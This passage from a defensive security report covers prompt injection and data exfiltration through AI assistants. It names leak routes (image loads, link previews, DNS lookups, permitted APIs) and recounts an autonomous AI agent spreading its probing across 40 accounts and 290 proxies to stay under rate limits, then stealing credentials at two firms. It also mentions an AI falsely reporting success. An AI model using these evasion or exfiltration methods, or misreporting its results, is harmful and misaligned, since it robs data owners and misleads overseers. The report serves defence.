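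| Mail tool returns the email | The email's text | Untrusted | Manager and sender | The text goes into a variable, and the planner sees only the variable's name |
| Quarantined model summarises it | The summary | Untrusted | Manager and sender | The software shows it to the manager but not to the planner |
| Manager asks to send the file to the address in the email | The second request | Trusted | Anyone | The planner may choose the send tool |
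| Quarantined model extracts the address | The address | Untrusted | Manager and sender | The address goes into a variable |
| Database tool returns the file | The customer file | Trusted | Account team | The file goes into a variable |
| Planner proposes to send the file | The address and the file together | Address untrusted, file trusted | File: account team only | The software refuses the call |

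The call fails both policies because the recipient's address is untrusted and the accountant is not among the people who may read the file. The labels record only where the address came from, so the software does not have to judge whether the email is honest and would refuse in the same way if it were a fraud.

If the firm's own customer record listed the accountant's address, the assistant could take it from there. The address would then be trusted, so the call would satisfy the trusted-action policy. The same would happen if the manager checked the address by phone and typed it in. A more cautious firm could require the call to satisfy both policies. Someone would then also have to add the accountant to the file's permitted readers.

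Prudentia, the agent that Kolluri and colleagues built on FIDES, can also ask the user to endorse a piece of outside text. If a harmless email lists ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But the system then treats everything in the endorsed email as trusted, so a user who endorses a malicious email lets its planted instructions direct the agent.

### Test results

The most recent results come from *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), which divided AgentDojo's tools among teams of agents to create MultiAgentDojo. The table compares these results with those of earlier tests. WASP is a benchmark for agents that use a web browser.

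| Test | Models | Design | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, Debenedetti and colleagues | GPT-4o | No added defence | Under 66% | Nearly half |
| AgentDojo, Costa and colleagues | GPT-4o | No added defence | 70–99%, depending on the service | 152 attacks |
| | | Label checks alone | 20–73% | 0 |
| | | FIDES with label checks | 41–59% | 0 |
| WASP, Kolluri and colleagues | Four OpenAI models | No label checks | 25–73%, with planted text present | 15–61% |
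| | | Prudentia | 50–85%, with planted text present | 0 |
| MultiAgentDojo, Peters-Gill and colleagues | Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 | No CaMeL | 28–87% | 0–36% |
| | | CaMeL in each agent separately | Substantially lower | 0–0.5% |
| | | CaMeL extended across agents | Generally a little lower still | 0 |

In Costa and colleagues' test, the policy checks stopped the attacks and the variables kept the agent useful. With its checks off, FIDES let 21 attacks through, about as many as the tool filter. With checks on, even a simple agent let none through, but its success on messaging tasks fell from 93% to 20%, because once it read an untrusted message, the checks blocked most of its later actions. FIDES completed 48% of the messaging tasks. It also did better with a stronger model, completing 41% of travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1, an early reasoning model.

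The finding of zero successful attacks against FIDES depends on what counts as an attack. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successes, which the researchers excluded after reviewing them by hand. Across all the designs they tested, the excluded cases included calls that the benchmark had scored as successes even though they were blocked, and messages that the policies permitted.

Label checks can also reduce the number of approvals an agent needs. Kolluri and colleagues counted the approvals each agent needed across all the AgentDojo tasks it completed with OpenAI's o3-mini. An agent that asked before every consequential call needed about 48, while FIDES needed about 19. Without any approvals, the first agent could complete 24% of the tasks and Prudentia 59%. On WASP, Prudentia needed no approvals, but the users' tasks there were only to post a comment or upvote a post, and neither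 requires the planner to read outside text.

CaMeL's benefit is harder to measure on newer models. Without it, GPT-5.5 carried out none of the 949 attacks tried on each model in MultiAgentDojo, Claude Fable 5 carried out 1.5%, and the older GPT-4.1 carried out 36%. But a low rate does not always mean that a model is hard to mislead. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite carried out only 2.1% of the attacks, but it completed just 28% of ordinary tasks and may often have failed at the attacker's task too.

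CaMeL also makes the assistant less capable. On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, it reduced task success by an average of 22 percentage points across the five models, and by 13 for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Many tasks failed because the planner had not foreseen a step that became necessary once the data arrived. A firm that uses GPT-5.5 would complete fewer tasks with no measured gain against these particular attacks, but it would get a limit that does not depend on how well the model resists the next attack. That tradeoff is probably worthwhile for an assistant with access to customer records but not for one that searches public web pages.

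Protecting each agent separately is not enough when agents give one another work. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a team of three agents to summarise job applications and send the summary to a colleague. Each agent ran CaMeL, and the first two correctly treated the database's contents as data. But the second included the summary in its request to the third. The third treated the whole request, including the summary, as its user's instructions and also sent the applicants' details to an outside address. The researchers' extension passes outside data between agents through a separate channel, with its labels attached, and stopped every attack in their test.

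Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect because they normally look at the screen before each action. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write out every branch in advance. The plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five on AgentDojo. Their agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks. Planted text could not add new actions, but a misleading screen could still make the agent take the wrong branch of its plan.

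All of these designs have trouble when the user wants the assistant to follow outside instructions. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and do what it says, and FIDES blocks most of them by design. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, that includes helpful third-party instructions in longer tasks such as shopping. An assistant has to follow these instructions to finish the task, so a defence that ignores all outside instructions will do badly on this benchmark.

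### What these designs cannot stop

The initial labels must be correct. Costa and colleagues infer an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, although someone may have shared it more widely. At the example firm, an employee might paste a stranger's text into an internal document that the system labels trusted, and any instructions planted in the text would then be trusted too. CaMeL and FIDES also assume that the tools are trustworthy, so they do not protect against malicious instructions in a tool's description.

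Planted text can still make a summary false or empty, because the quarantined model has to read it. An outsider may also learn something from which calls the assistant makes, even if no confidential text leaves. FIDES does not prevent such leaks, because a rule strict enough to stop them would block most useful work. Peters-Gill and colleagues add that CaMeL's current software can lose a label when an untrusted value only decides which branch of the program runs.

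Most importantly, these designs trust the user. If a departing salesman tells the assistant to send the customer list to his private address, the system labels both the instruction and the address as trusted because he supplied them, so the trusted-action policy allows the call. If the firm also requires permitted flow, the software will refuse to send the list, but the salesman can still ask to see it on screen and copy it. A thief with his password can do the same. To limit what either of them can take, the firm has to rely on controls such as assigned cases, daily caps and a second person's approval for bulk exports.

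## Controlling the routes by which data can leave

Even if an assistant follows planted instructions and opens a customer's record, the record still has to reach the attacker. If the example firm has closed the routes out, the attack only produces a bad answer on an employee's screen. Ordinary software can control egress, the traffic that leaves a system, without judging what a text means. Willison (2026) praised OpenAI's Lockdown Mode because its limits don't depend on an AI system that an attacker could mislead.

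### The routes an assistant opens

| Route | How data leaves | Control | Where it operates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link in an answer | The address contains data, and someone clicks it or a chat program fetches a preview | Remove links to unlisted sites; turn off previews | The program that displays the answer; chat settings |
| Image in an answer | The browser requests the picture when the answer appears | Block automatic loading of outside pictures | The user's browser |
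| Web request | The address or search terms contain data | Allow only listed sites, or use stored copies of pages | An outbound proxy, or the provider's servers |
| Message | The text or attachment contains data | Write drafts only, or take recipients from the firm's records | The mail or chat server |
| Shared document | A link opens the file without a login | Forbid public links; share only with named people | The file store |
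| Code the assistant runs | The program opens a connection | Allow no network access | A firewall around the sandbox |
| Call to another service | The values passed to the tool contain data | Connect only approved services; require approval for sensitive calls | The gateway between the assistant and its tools |

EchoLeak and SearchLeak both got data out of Copilot through image loading. A web page can limit this with a content security policy, which tells the browser which sites the page may load content from. Microsoft used such a policy in May 2023 to stop Bing Chat from loading most images, according to *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on Embrace The Red by Johann Rehberger, the security researcher who had reported the problem. The safest policy blocks all outside images, so nobody has to maintain a list of allowed sites, though staff lose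 some logos and charts.

A link can leak data even if nobody clicks it, because Slack, Telegram and similar programs fetch linked pages to show a preview. The security firm PromptArmor warns that this sends the same request as a click. Willison (2024) notes that a program that posts to Slack can turn off previews for its own messages.

Messages and documents that stay inside the firm can also leak data, as Copilot Cowork's messages to its own user did. OpenAI's help page for its *Lockdown Mode* setting advises administrators not to let an assistant change anything in a connected app unless they are sure an attacker cannot see the result. For instance, a supplier may be able to see a comment on a shared project.

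The firm also has to know whose network a request leaves from. If it runs an agent on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, the agent's traffic can pass through the same firewall and domain lists as other programs' traffic, according to AWS. A hosted assistant may instead send requests from its provider's machines. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes a demonstrated leak from a Gmail account through ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool for long research tasks. The data left from OpenAI's cloud, so the victim's own network defences could not have detected it. For products like this, the firm has to rely on the provider's settings.

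### Lists of allowed destinations

On its own network, the firm can block all outgoing connections except the few that a task needs. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes this design for agents on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. An agent can look up site names, reach the gateway to its tools, and connect to a short list of outside sites, typically just the model's address. Code sandboxes usually get no outside access. If a task needs the internet, the request needs approval and the traffic goes through an outbound proxy, a server that makes connections for other programs and can inspect or refuse them.

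Some code needs outside software packages, so OpenAI supplies them to ChatGPT's code sandbox through internal proxies while blocking general internet access (Willison, 2026, *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment*).

A proxy is useful only if programs can't bypass it. In *Permission Denied* (2026), a test of coding agents under security restrictions, the proxy allowed connections to 205 domains, and a firewall rejected any traffic that didn't go through the proxy, including traffic from programs the agent had started. Before each run, the researchers checked that forbidden connections failed and permitted ones worked. The example firm could run both checks whenever it changes its network.

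Even a short list of allowed sites can include one that accepts data from anyone. In January 2026, Willison described a leak in the email assistant Superhuman AI that could send the contents of dozens of messages to an attacker's online form. The assistant's rules allowed images from a Google domain that also hosts forms, which anyone can create.

Shortening the list of allowed sites would not have prevented the Claude Cowork leak, because the agent needed the site involved, Anthropic's own API. Willison explains that the agent could upload files there to an attacker's account. A list of sites does not distinguish between accounts, but the firm's proxy could do so by adding the firm's own key to every request to the API and refusing requests that arrive with a different key.

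Before approving a site, the firm should find out whether an outsider could hold an account there, collect data through it or use it to redirect visitors. It should also check what each entry on the approved list covers. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the documentation for the function Claude uses to open web pages, states that an entry for a domain includes its subdomains. Anthropic also warns that letters from other alphabets can make a different domain look identical to an approved one.

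### Checking the address at the moment of connection

To connect to a site by name, a program first looks up the site's numerical address. Whoever controls the domain sets that address and can change it. In a June 2026 draft on MCP security, Mohiuddin warns that a name can lead to a public address when the software checks it and to an internal address when the software connects. A redirect can have the same effect.

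The tool that fetches web pages often runs inside the firm's network, so an attacker's link could make it contact systems that outsiders cannot reach, including the metadata service that supplies credentials to cloud machines. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) recommends blocking requests to internal addresses and administrative services unless they are clearly needed.

*OpenAgenet* (2026), a proposed design for networks of agents, requires checks before the name lookup, after it, just before the connection and after every redirect. The simplest way to do this is to look up the name once, check the resulting IP address, connect to that same address, and repeat the process for each redirect. OWASP's *A10 2021 Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)* (2021) recommends turning redirects off and advises against relying on lists of forbidden addresses, because attackers know many ways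 around them.

A name lookup can also carry data, because the query may reach a server outside the firm. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes an outbound path from ChatGPT's supposedly isolated code sandbox. It used name lookups, and OpenAI closed it on 20 February 2026, according to Claw Times.

AWS took longer to close a similar gap in a sandbox for agents' code. BeyondTrust (2026), the security company that reported the gap, says AWS withdrew its first fix and decided in December 2025 to change the documentation instead. AWS fixed the gap in April 2026, a month after BeyondTrust published its findings. Until then, customers had less isolation than they might have expected from the word "sandbox". Controlling lookups is not enough by itself either, because a program can connect directly to a numerical address, as AWS's *Network architecture*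 notes.

### What data-loss-prevention software recognises

Data-loss-prevention software inspects outgoing messages, files and web requests for sensitive content. It can recognise files that the firm has registered, labels such as "confidential", and data in fixed formats, such as payment card numbers. Some tools use a language model to find personal details in ordinary text. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, for example, marks eight kinds of text, including names, phone numbers, account numbers and secrets.

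Data loss prevention software is good at catching mistakes, such as an employee attaching the wrong spreadsheet. It is less reliable when sensitive material has no distinctive form. For example, an AI assistant's summary of an acquisition plan may contain no account number, registered file or label for the software to detect.

Checking each request separately can also miss a large leak. Suppose the example firm blocks any message that contains more than 20 customers' addresses. If an assistant sent 500 messages with 20 addresses each, every message would pass and 10,000 addresses would leave. To catch this, the software has to keep running totals for each session, account and destination.

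Limits on total volume protect large data sets better than small ones. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends rate limits, quotas and fixed formats on outgoing traffic to protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A large model's weights can fill a terabyte, so a tight limit could delay a thief for a long time. The example firm's 500,000 customer records, at 200 bytes each, would fill only 100 megabytes, and a limit loose enough for 2,000 people's daily work would probably let them through.

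### The Silent Egress experiment

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay, 2026) compared warnings in the prompt with controls on the network. The researchers gave a web tool to a small open model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. They placed sensitive data in the model's input and asked it to summarise a web page containing planted instructions. A separate server recorded any requests that reached the simulated attacker.

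The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of 480 runs (88%), which covered 16 versions of the attack with 30 runs of each. In 95% of these successful attacks, the answer shown to the user looked harmless. The agent never contacted that server in 120 runs with ordinary pages.

The researchers then added defences against one version of the attack that had always worked.

| Defence | Runs in which a request reached the attacker, out of 30 |
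|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| Stronger instructions in the prompt | 20 |
| Markers around outside text | 30 |
| Both prompt defences | 17 |
| List of allowed domains | 0 |
| Checks for suspicious addresses | 0 |
| Filter for sensitive keywords | 0 |
| Filter for random-looking text | 0 |
| All defences together | 0 |

The domain list was bound to score zero if the software worked, because the attacker's domain was not on it. The result is still useful because the agent tried to send data in all 30 of those runs and the list stopped it every time. With only 30 runs per defence, the difference between 20 and 17 could easily be due to chance.

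The two content filters are harder to assess because the agent attempted to send data in only seven runs with the keyword filter and in none with the filter for random-looking text. A filter that inspects finished requests should not change what the model first tries to send, though Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided random-looking text when this filter was active. With so few attempts, the results for both filters are weak evidence that data-loss-prevention software would stop such an attack.

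The setup favoured the attacker, since the secret was in plain view and the model had few other instructions. Lan and colleagues argue that more capable models may follow planted instructions more reliably, but GPT-5.5's results in MultiAgentDojo suggest that at least some do not. The 88% figure should not be taken as an estimate for a current office assistant.

The test of the domain list favoured the defender, because the attacker used an obviously unfamiliar domain. According to the paper, a real attacker might use a compromised legitimate site or a redirect from a trusted one. The test also covered only web requests, so a DNS lookup could have gone undetected.

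### OpenAI's rule for opening links

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a rule based on a link's exact address instead of its site. OpenAI's crawler, a program that records public web pages, has no access to users' conversations. If the crawler has already found an address, the address is unlikely to contain a user's private data, so ChatGPT may open it automatically. Otherwise, ChatGPT looks for another site or warns the user.

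OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes Safe Url, a system that checks whether a request would send out information from the conversation. If it would, the system either blocks the request or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. Safe Url also covers OpenAI's Atlas browser and the searches that Deep Research makes.

Anthropic also stops Claude's web tool from opening addresses the model made up. However, the tool used to follow links on pages it had already opened. According to Willison (2026), this flaw led to the July 2026 leak from Claude chat, in which the researcher Ayush Paul learned a user's name and other details from the series of links Claude chose to follow. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links.

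Developers also need to be careful about which addresses they treat as the user's own. If an application places an incoming email in the same field as the employee's request, Claude's tool will accept links from the email too. A newer version of Anthropic's documentation describes a setting that excludes addresses found only in the results of the developer's own tools, but this does not help when the email is in the user's message.

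According to Embrace The Red, OpenAI acknowledges in its technical paper that its rule leaves a gap. Even if every address is public, an attacker who can see which pages the assistant opens may learn something from the choice.

### A leakage budget

The amount of information in that choice has an upper limit. If planted instructions can direct the assistant to any of N allowed pages, each request can carry at most log₂(N) bits. For a fixed number of requests:

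maximum leakage in bits = number of requests × log₂(N)

Suppose the assistant can choose freely among 1,024 pages, and the attacker can see every visit. Each request can carry log₂(1,024) = 10 bits, so a cap of five requests limits the leak to 50 bits. A random 40-character key drawn from 64 symbols contains 40 × 6 = 240 bits. Five requests could therefore reveal only about a fifth of the key.

Fifty bits is still enough to leak many smaller secrets. Identifying one of the example firm's 500,000 customers takes only 19 bits, sending a six-digit login code takes 20, and sending a ten-letter name takes at most about 47. The cap would help protect the key but would not have prevented a leak like the one Paul demonstrated.

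Limiting the number of requests usually reduces leakage more than limiting the number of pages. Halving the pages from 1,024 to 512 removes only one bit per request, or five bits over five requests. Embrace The Red suggests preventing an assistant from opening the same page twice in a session. This would make almost no difference with five requests and 1,024 pages. But if the attacker could observe only 36 pages, it would limit the total leakage to about 140 bits, even without a cap on requests.

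The calculation leaves out several things:

- **Repeated use.** Anthropic's web tool has an optional cap, and the newer documentation says it applies to a single turn of the conversation. With a cap of five, ten turns could carry 500 bits. Several users' sessions could also leak different parts of the same secret.
- **Timing.** If the attacker could distinguish 16 possible delays before each request, every request could carry four more bits, which would raise the total for five requests from 50 to 70.
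- **Other routes.** Search terms, pictures, messages and calls to other services each need their own limit, and the firm has to add their totals together.
- **Text in the address.** The formula assumes that the assistant can only choose among fixed addresses. If it could write 200 characters of an address using 64 symbols, one request could carry 1,200 bits, enough for five of the keys.

The firm should therefore first stop the assistant from composing addresses, and then set the cap according to the secret it wants to protect. Suppose it wants at least 128 bits of the 240-bit key to remain unknown, so that guessing them is impractical. It can then allow up to 112 bits to leak over the key's lifetime. At 10 bits per request, the cap is 11 requests in total across all sessions that can read the key.

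A cap of eleven requests would be too low for most research tasks, so it would usually be better to keep the key out of those sessions or replace it before enough of it could leak. A cap offers almost no protection for a six-digit code, because a single request that leaks 10 bits would narrow a million possibilities to about a thousand.

### Strict lists and open web access

A strict list of allowed sites suits an agent with a narrow job. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) gives the example of an agent that copies customer data into Salesforce and needs to reach only two sites. The example firm's support assistant is similar because it can answer most customers from their records and the product manuals.

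A research assistant has to visit sites that nobody listed in advance. OpenAI argues that rigid lists would produce frequent warnings, and people would learn to click through them. Its rule based on public addresses allows much broader browsing, but it lacks the firm guarantee that comes with having no outside connection.

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode gives up some features to reduce the risk of data theft. It limits browsing to stored pages, which may be out of date, and disables Deep Research. In workspaces managed by an employer, it does not automatically disable connected apps, so an administrator has to choose which ones to allow. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, has said that the loss of features is worthwhile for people at high risk.

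Another option, which Meta's Rule of Two also allows, is to search the public web first, then turn web search off before opening the private data. OpenAI's developer guide *Deep research* suggests dividing research into these phases. For example, an account manager could gather news about an industry, turn web search off, and then compare the news with a customer's orders.

The phases are harder to separate when the private data determines what to search for. If the manager wants to know which of 300 customers have announced layoffs, the searches must include the customers' names. Embrace The Red's *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data* warns that data from one connected service can end up in requests to another during a task that runs for more than ten minutes without supervision. The manager could first approve the 300 names, then let the assistant search for them without access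 to mail or order histories. The search provider would still receive the names, so this works only if the firm is willing to share its customer list with that provider.

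## Detecting mapping and bulk extraction in the logs

Limits on access and outgoing traffic make a theft slower and smaller, but they don't stop a thief who stays within them. The example firm may still notice such a thief in its logs, the records of what each account did, if the logs are detailed enough to distinguish a theft from a busy day's work and the staff who check alarms have time to look at each one.

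### What to record

A database log might show only that the assistant's account ran a query at 10:42. Nobody could tell from that entry whether a support worker had asked for a customer's address or an email from a stranger had led the assistant to fetch it. For each tool call, the firm should record the time and the following details.

| Detail | Example | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
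| Person | Support worker 114 | Whose login to check |
| Agent | Support assistant | Whether the employee or the software made the call |
| Credential | Reference number of the token for one case | Which token to revoke |
| Tool and arguments | "Open customer record", with the customer number | What the assistant tried to do |
| Records returned | One record and its number, or a refusal | Which customers the incident affects |
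| Destination | The worker's screen | Whether the data left the firm |
| Text that prompted the call | The worker's request and the email the assistant had read | Whose words may have led to the call |

The log should record a reference number for the credential, never the key itself, because anyone who can read a logged key can use it.

The text that prompted an action is the hardest part to record, because a model's output can depend on anything in its input. The firm can store the employee's request and a reference to each email, file or web page in that input. If the employee asked only for a summary of the week's mail, and the assistant opened 30 customer records after reading a stranger's email, text planted in that email is the likely cause. If the employee asked for the 30 records, the investigator should look at the employee or at someone using the employee's password.

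The log also has to record an agent's verified identity separately from the name it gives itself. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026), a researcher who runs decoy servers describes a credential thief whose requests carried the names of well-known AI companies' web crawlers. Looking up a request's network address was enough to show that it didn't come from the company it named.

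The gateway between the assistant and its tools should write the log entries, and each database should keep its own log. The model's own account of its actions is no substitute for either. The firm can then compare the two logs every day. If the database logged 4,100 opened records and the gateway logged 4,000, either the gateway failed to log 100 of them or someone bypassed it.

Storing the logs costs little. If each entry takes 20 kilobytes, including the text, the firm's 50,000 daily tool calls would fill one gigabyte.

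Privacy is a more serious concern. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* warns against putting sensitive content in a general audit log, where any administrator could read it. An attacker who took over an administrator's account could also harvest the firm's secrets from the log. The firm could keep the text in a separate store that investigators can open only with a second person's approval, and put just a reference to it in the general log.

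### Missing entries

Even a properly configured log may be incomplete. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman, chief technology officer of Pistachio, noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes opened a file and returned its contents without a matching entry in the audit log. Korman wrote in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* that users could exploit the flaw to open files undetected. According to Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025), the gap affected files in SharePoint Online, Microsoft's service for storing and sharing company documents.

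Korman found the flaw by chance, and triggering it took no complex technique. Neowin's *Microsoft Copilot's quiet flaw exposes audit log failures* reports that Microsoft fixed Copilot in August but said it would not tell customers, so Korman published the flaw himself. The gap in the log had lasted at least six weeks by then. An organisation investigating a departing employee that summer could have searched the log, found nothing and wrongly concluded that the employee had taken nothing.

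Microsoft's customers could have discovered the gap in the log, even though they could not have repaired it. The example firm can use a test account to ask the assistant for a known file every day, then check that the expected log entry appears. One daily test could easily miss a fault that affects only some requests, so the firm should vary the wording and file type.

Logs can also expire before investigators need them. Microsoft logs Copilot activity automatically when an organisation has auditing turned on. It charges by use to log activity in other companies' AI applications, and keeps those logs for 180 days. In the Binance case, the intruders first infected an engineer's machine with malicious software in June and stole the money in late October, up to 150 days later. If the logs were kept for 180 days, an investigator would have had as little as a month after the theft to save the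 earliest entries. A less conspicuous theft might go unnoticed for longer than that.

### Five patterns

Anthropic found that attackers such as GTG-20006 now rebuild their tools as soon as security products detect them, which weakens detection based on fixed signatures. Detection based on behaviour is less affected, because an attacker with a new tool still has to find the data and read it.

| Pattern | Simple measure | Innocent cause |
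|---|---|---|
| Many resources touched quickly | Different records, files or machines per ten minutes | A backup, or a search program indexing the file store |
| Many failed guesses | Different names refused or not found per hour | A renamed folder that breaks a program's links |
| Listing without follow-up work | Calls that list things, divided by calls that open or change them | IT staff making an inventory |
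| New combination of systems | Pairs of systems used in one session that nobody in the same job has used together for 90 days | A new project or a change of job |
| Reading far beyond the task | Records opened, divided by records the task concerns | A product recall that affects many customers |

The firm needs to count the customer records each user opens over both a short period, to catch a fast theft early, and a long one, to catch a slow theft that the short count would miss. A support worker who handles 40 cases in an eight-hour day opens about one customer record every 12 minutes, so opening ten different customers' records in ten minutes would be unusual. A program that copied 1,000 records a second would pass that threshold at once. A thief who spread 200 records over the day would open only about four in ten minutes, which a worker might also do when several short questions arrive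 together, but the day's total would stand out at five times the usual number.

The number of different names in failed requests is a better sign of guessing than the number of failures. A program with a broken link may request the same missing file thousands of times, but someone guessing has no reason to repeat a name that just failed, so nearly every request contains a new one.

An inventory by the IT department looks almost exactly like an intruder's mapping, since both list hundreds of servers and do little else. The firm can run the inventory under a separate identity and exempt that identity from the alarm. The exemption should cover only the inventory's usual queries and hours, because otherwise an intruder who stole the identity could map the network without raising an alarm.

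An account that accesses a new combination of systems can be suspicious even at low volume. At the water utility in Monterrey, an office account's first connection to the server linked to the water controls would have stood out before anyone had time to guess passwords.

The firm can easily measure how much support staff read beyond their task, because each case names a customer. It can't measure this directly for an analyst with an open question, so it can only compare the analyst with others in the same job. It should also compare AI assistants with each other, since software routinely opens more files in a minute than a person does.

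All these comparisons assume that past activity was innocent. If a thief was already at work when the firm measured what was normal, the measurements include the theft.

### The attack on Perplexity

An AI agent spent about two weeks in October and November 2026 trying to steal credentials from Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine. Markovic (2026), in *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies*, reports that the attacker wanted access to Amazon Bedrock, an AWS service that offers models from several companies.

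The attacker created the first accounts between 24 and 28 October and explored quietly. On 2 November the agent switched to mass requests and sent about 48,000 in 13 minutes, an average of about 62 a second with a peak above 200. Two 15-minute bursts the next day contained about 9,300 and 12,700 requests, or roughly 10 and 14 a second.

Perplexity limited the number of requests from each account. According to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026), the attacker signed up for a new account whenever a limit took effect, so no single account showed the full extent of the probing. In total, the attacker used more than 40 accounts and about 290 proxies, which disguised where the traffic came from.

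If the attacker had divided the largest burst evenly among 40 accounts and 290 proxies, each account would have sent 1,200 requests, or about 92 a minute, and each proxy would have sent about 13 a minute. A browser can send 13 requests while loading a single page. Limits of 100 requests a minute per account and 20 per network address would not have blocked any of this traffic.

The accounts were much easier to spot as a group, because they were all new, used disposable email addresses and were scanning the same parts of the service. The Hacker News says Perplexity noticed a "wave of brand-new accounts" working systematically through its APIs, the addresses at which other programs can call its service. The requests covered 28,000 guessed addresses, while few genuine new customers would try as many as ten.

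The example firm could combine activity across accounts in the same way. Suppose it raises an alarm when one account makes more than 20 failed requests in an hour. An intruder with 40 stolen logins could make 800 failed guesses an hour without triggering it. If the firm also counted the different names that failed across all accounts, it would see the hourly total jump from its usual 60 to 860.

Counting by network address would not have helped much, and attackers can now have AI agents change addresses for them. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a separate campaign in which AI agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. The agents solved technical problems and switched addresses without an operator. A firm that reviewed its logs each morning could have found the attack only after it was over.

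Part of the Perplexity attack was too slow to trigger any alarm for sudden bursts of requests. The agent guessed the names of configuration files and secrets stored in Amazon's S3 storage service, and AWS's audit log recorded 3,681 failed lookups over 14 hours, or about one every 14 seconds. The lookups contained more than 3,300 different names, so about nine in ten tried a new one. That pattern fits guessing rather than a broken link, which would repeat the same name.

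Perplexity's controls stopped the attack without relying on anyone to monitor it. The company checked the destination of each outgoing request at the moment of connection, which blocked every attempt to reach its internal services. Its authorisation checks blocked the agent's attempts to gain higher privileges and open other customers' data. The agent opened no private files in storage, and the probing stopped within a week of the largest burst.

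Perplexity credits the detection to its own commercial agent platform, Perplexity Computer, which flagged the requests in the application logs and alerted the security team. But a simple count of requests from new accounts would probably have revealed a burst of 48,000 too. The alert came on 2 November, five to nine days after the attacker created the first accounts. The quiet exploration before then was harder to detect than the burst, and a more patient attacker might have continued it for much longer.

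While the attack was still under way, Perplexity traced it to a server where the attacker had left more than 10,000 files open to anyone. The files showed that the agent ran on Cairn, an open-source framework for testing computer security, and had also attacked two other companies, which fared worse. Perplexity notified both on 4 November but has not named them.

At one company, the agent found a customer's access token in the history of a code repository. Someone had deleted the token from the code but had not revoked it, so it still worked, and the agent used it to take administrative control of that customer's workspace. According to ThreatRoundup's *One Prompt, 276 Tasks* (2026), the agent also got into internal systems and obtained AWS credentials. At the other company, it broke into a demonstration system, set up a way to return, and took stored passwords, AWS keys and secrets from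 the software that managed the servers. The agent did not get the Bedrock access it was looking for at either company.

Neither company has commented, and the details come from the agent's own logs. Perplexity warns that the logs may overstate what happened. This is plausible because Claude's output in the GTG-1002 campaign included false reports of success.

A firm can't rely on failed guesses alone, as the stolen customer token shows. Someone with a valid token may make no failed requests, and their activity looks like a customer logging in. Better signals in that case would be an administrator's session from an unfamiliar place, or sudden requests to systems that the customer had never used.

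### Why most alarms are false

Thefts are rare compared with ordinary sessions, so even an accurate rule produces mostly false alarms. Let p be the share of sessions in which someone is misusing the assistant, d the share of those bad sessions that trigger the alarm, and f the share of normal sessions that trigger it. Then:

share of alarms that are real = d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

Suppose one of the example firm's 10,000 daily sessions is bad, and a rule detects 95% of bad sessions with a false-alarm rate of 1%. On an average day, the rule produces 0.95 real alarms and about 100 false ones, so under 1% of alarms are real. At ten minutes each, checking them all would take two people a full day. The staff would soon learn that almost all alarms are false, and might dismiss the real one along with the others.

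The firm could require a second signal before it alerts anyone. Suppose this signal detects 90% of bad sessions, also with a 1% false-alarm rate, and is independent of the first. Together, the two would detect 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of bad sessions, down from 95%. But only one normal session in 10,000 would trigger both, so false alarms would fall from about 100 a day to about one, and about 46% of alarms would be real.

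The table shows how much that figure depends on the assumptions.

| Rule | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 0.95 | 100 | 0.9% |
| Two independent signals | 0.855 | 1 | 46% |
| Two signals, if the second also triggers in a fifth of the first one's false alarms | 0.855 | 20 | 4% |
| Two independent signals, if only one session in a million is bad | 0.00855 | 1 | 0.8% |

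The two signals are probably not independent. A normal session that triggers one is probably more likely than other normal sessions to trigger the second, because the same innocent event often causes both. At the end of the month, someone in accounts may open hundreds of invoices and combine two systems that they rarely use together. During a product recall, support workers read records quickly and look far beyond their assigned cases.

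In a real attack, a thief who reads slowly may stay below both thresholds, which would make the combined detection rate lower than 85.5%. A gap in the audit log, like the one in Copilot's, could disable every signal that uses that log.

The firm can reduce the overlap by combining signals from different sources. Splunk's guide gives the example of a sign-in to Copilot that passed a second identity check but came from a device the organisation did not manage. An employee's home computer could trigger that signal, but a busy month-end would not. Even signals from different sources may not be independent, so the firm can count how often they occur together in a month of ordinary sessions and use the measured rate in the formula.

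The last row of the table is the most discouraging, because one bad session a day is a lot for a firm of this size. If there were only one every hundred days, the firm would check about a hundred false alarms for each bad session. That may still be acceptable, since it is about one alarm a day. Without the second signal, the firm would check about 10,000 false alarms for each bad session.

A weak alarm can still be useful if responding to it takes little effort. Instead of sending all 100 daily alarms to an investigator, the software could ask the employee to confirm the request on another device. This would take an employee working late a few seconds and would block a thief who had only the password. It would not stop a dishonest employee, who can confirm their own request.

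### Canary tokens

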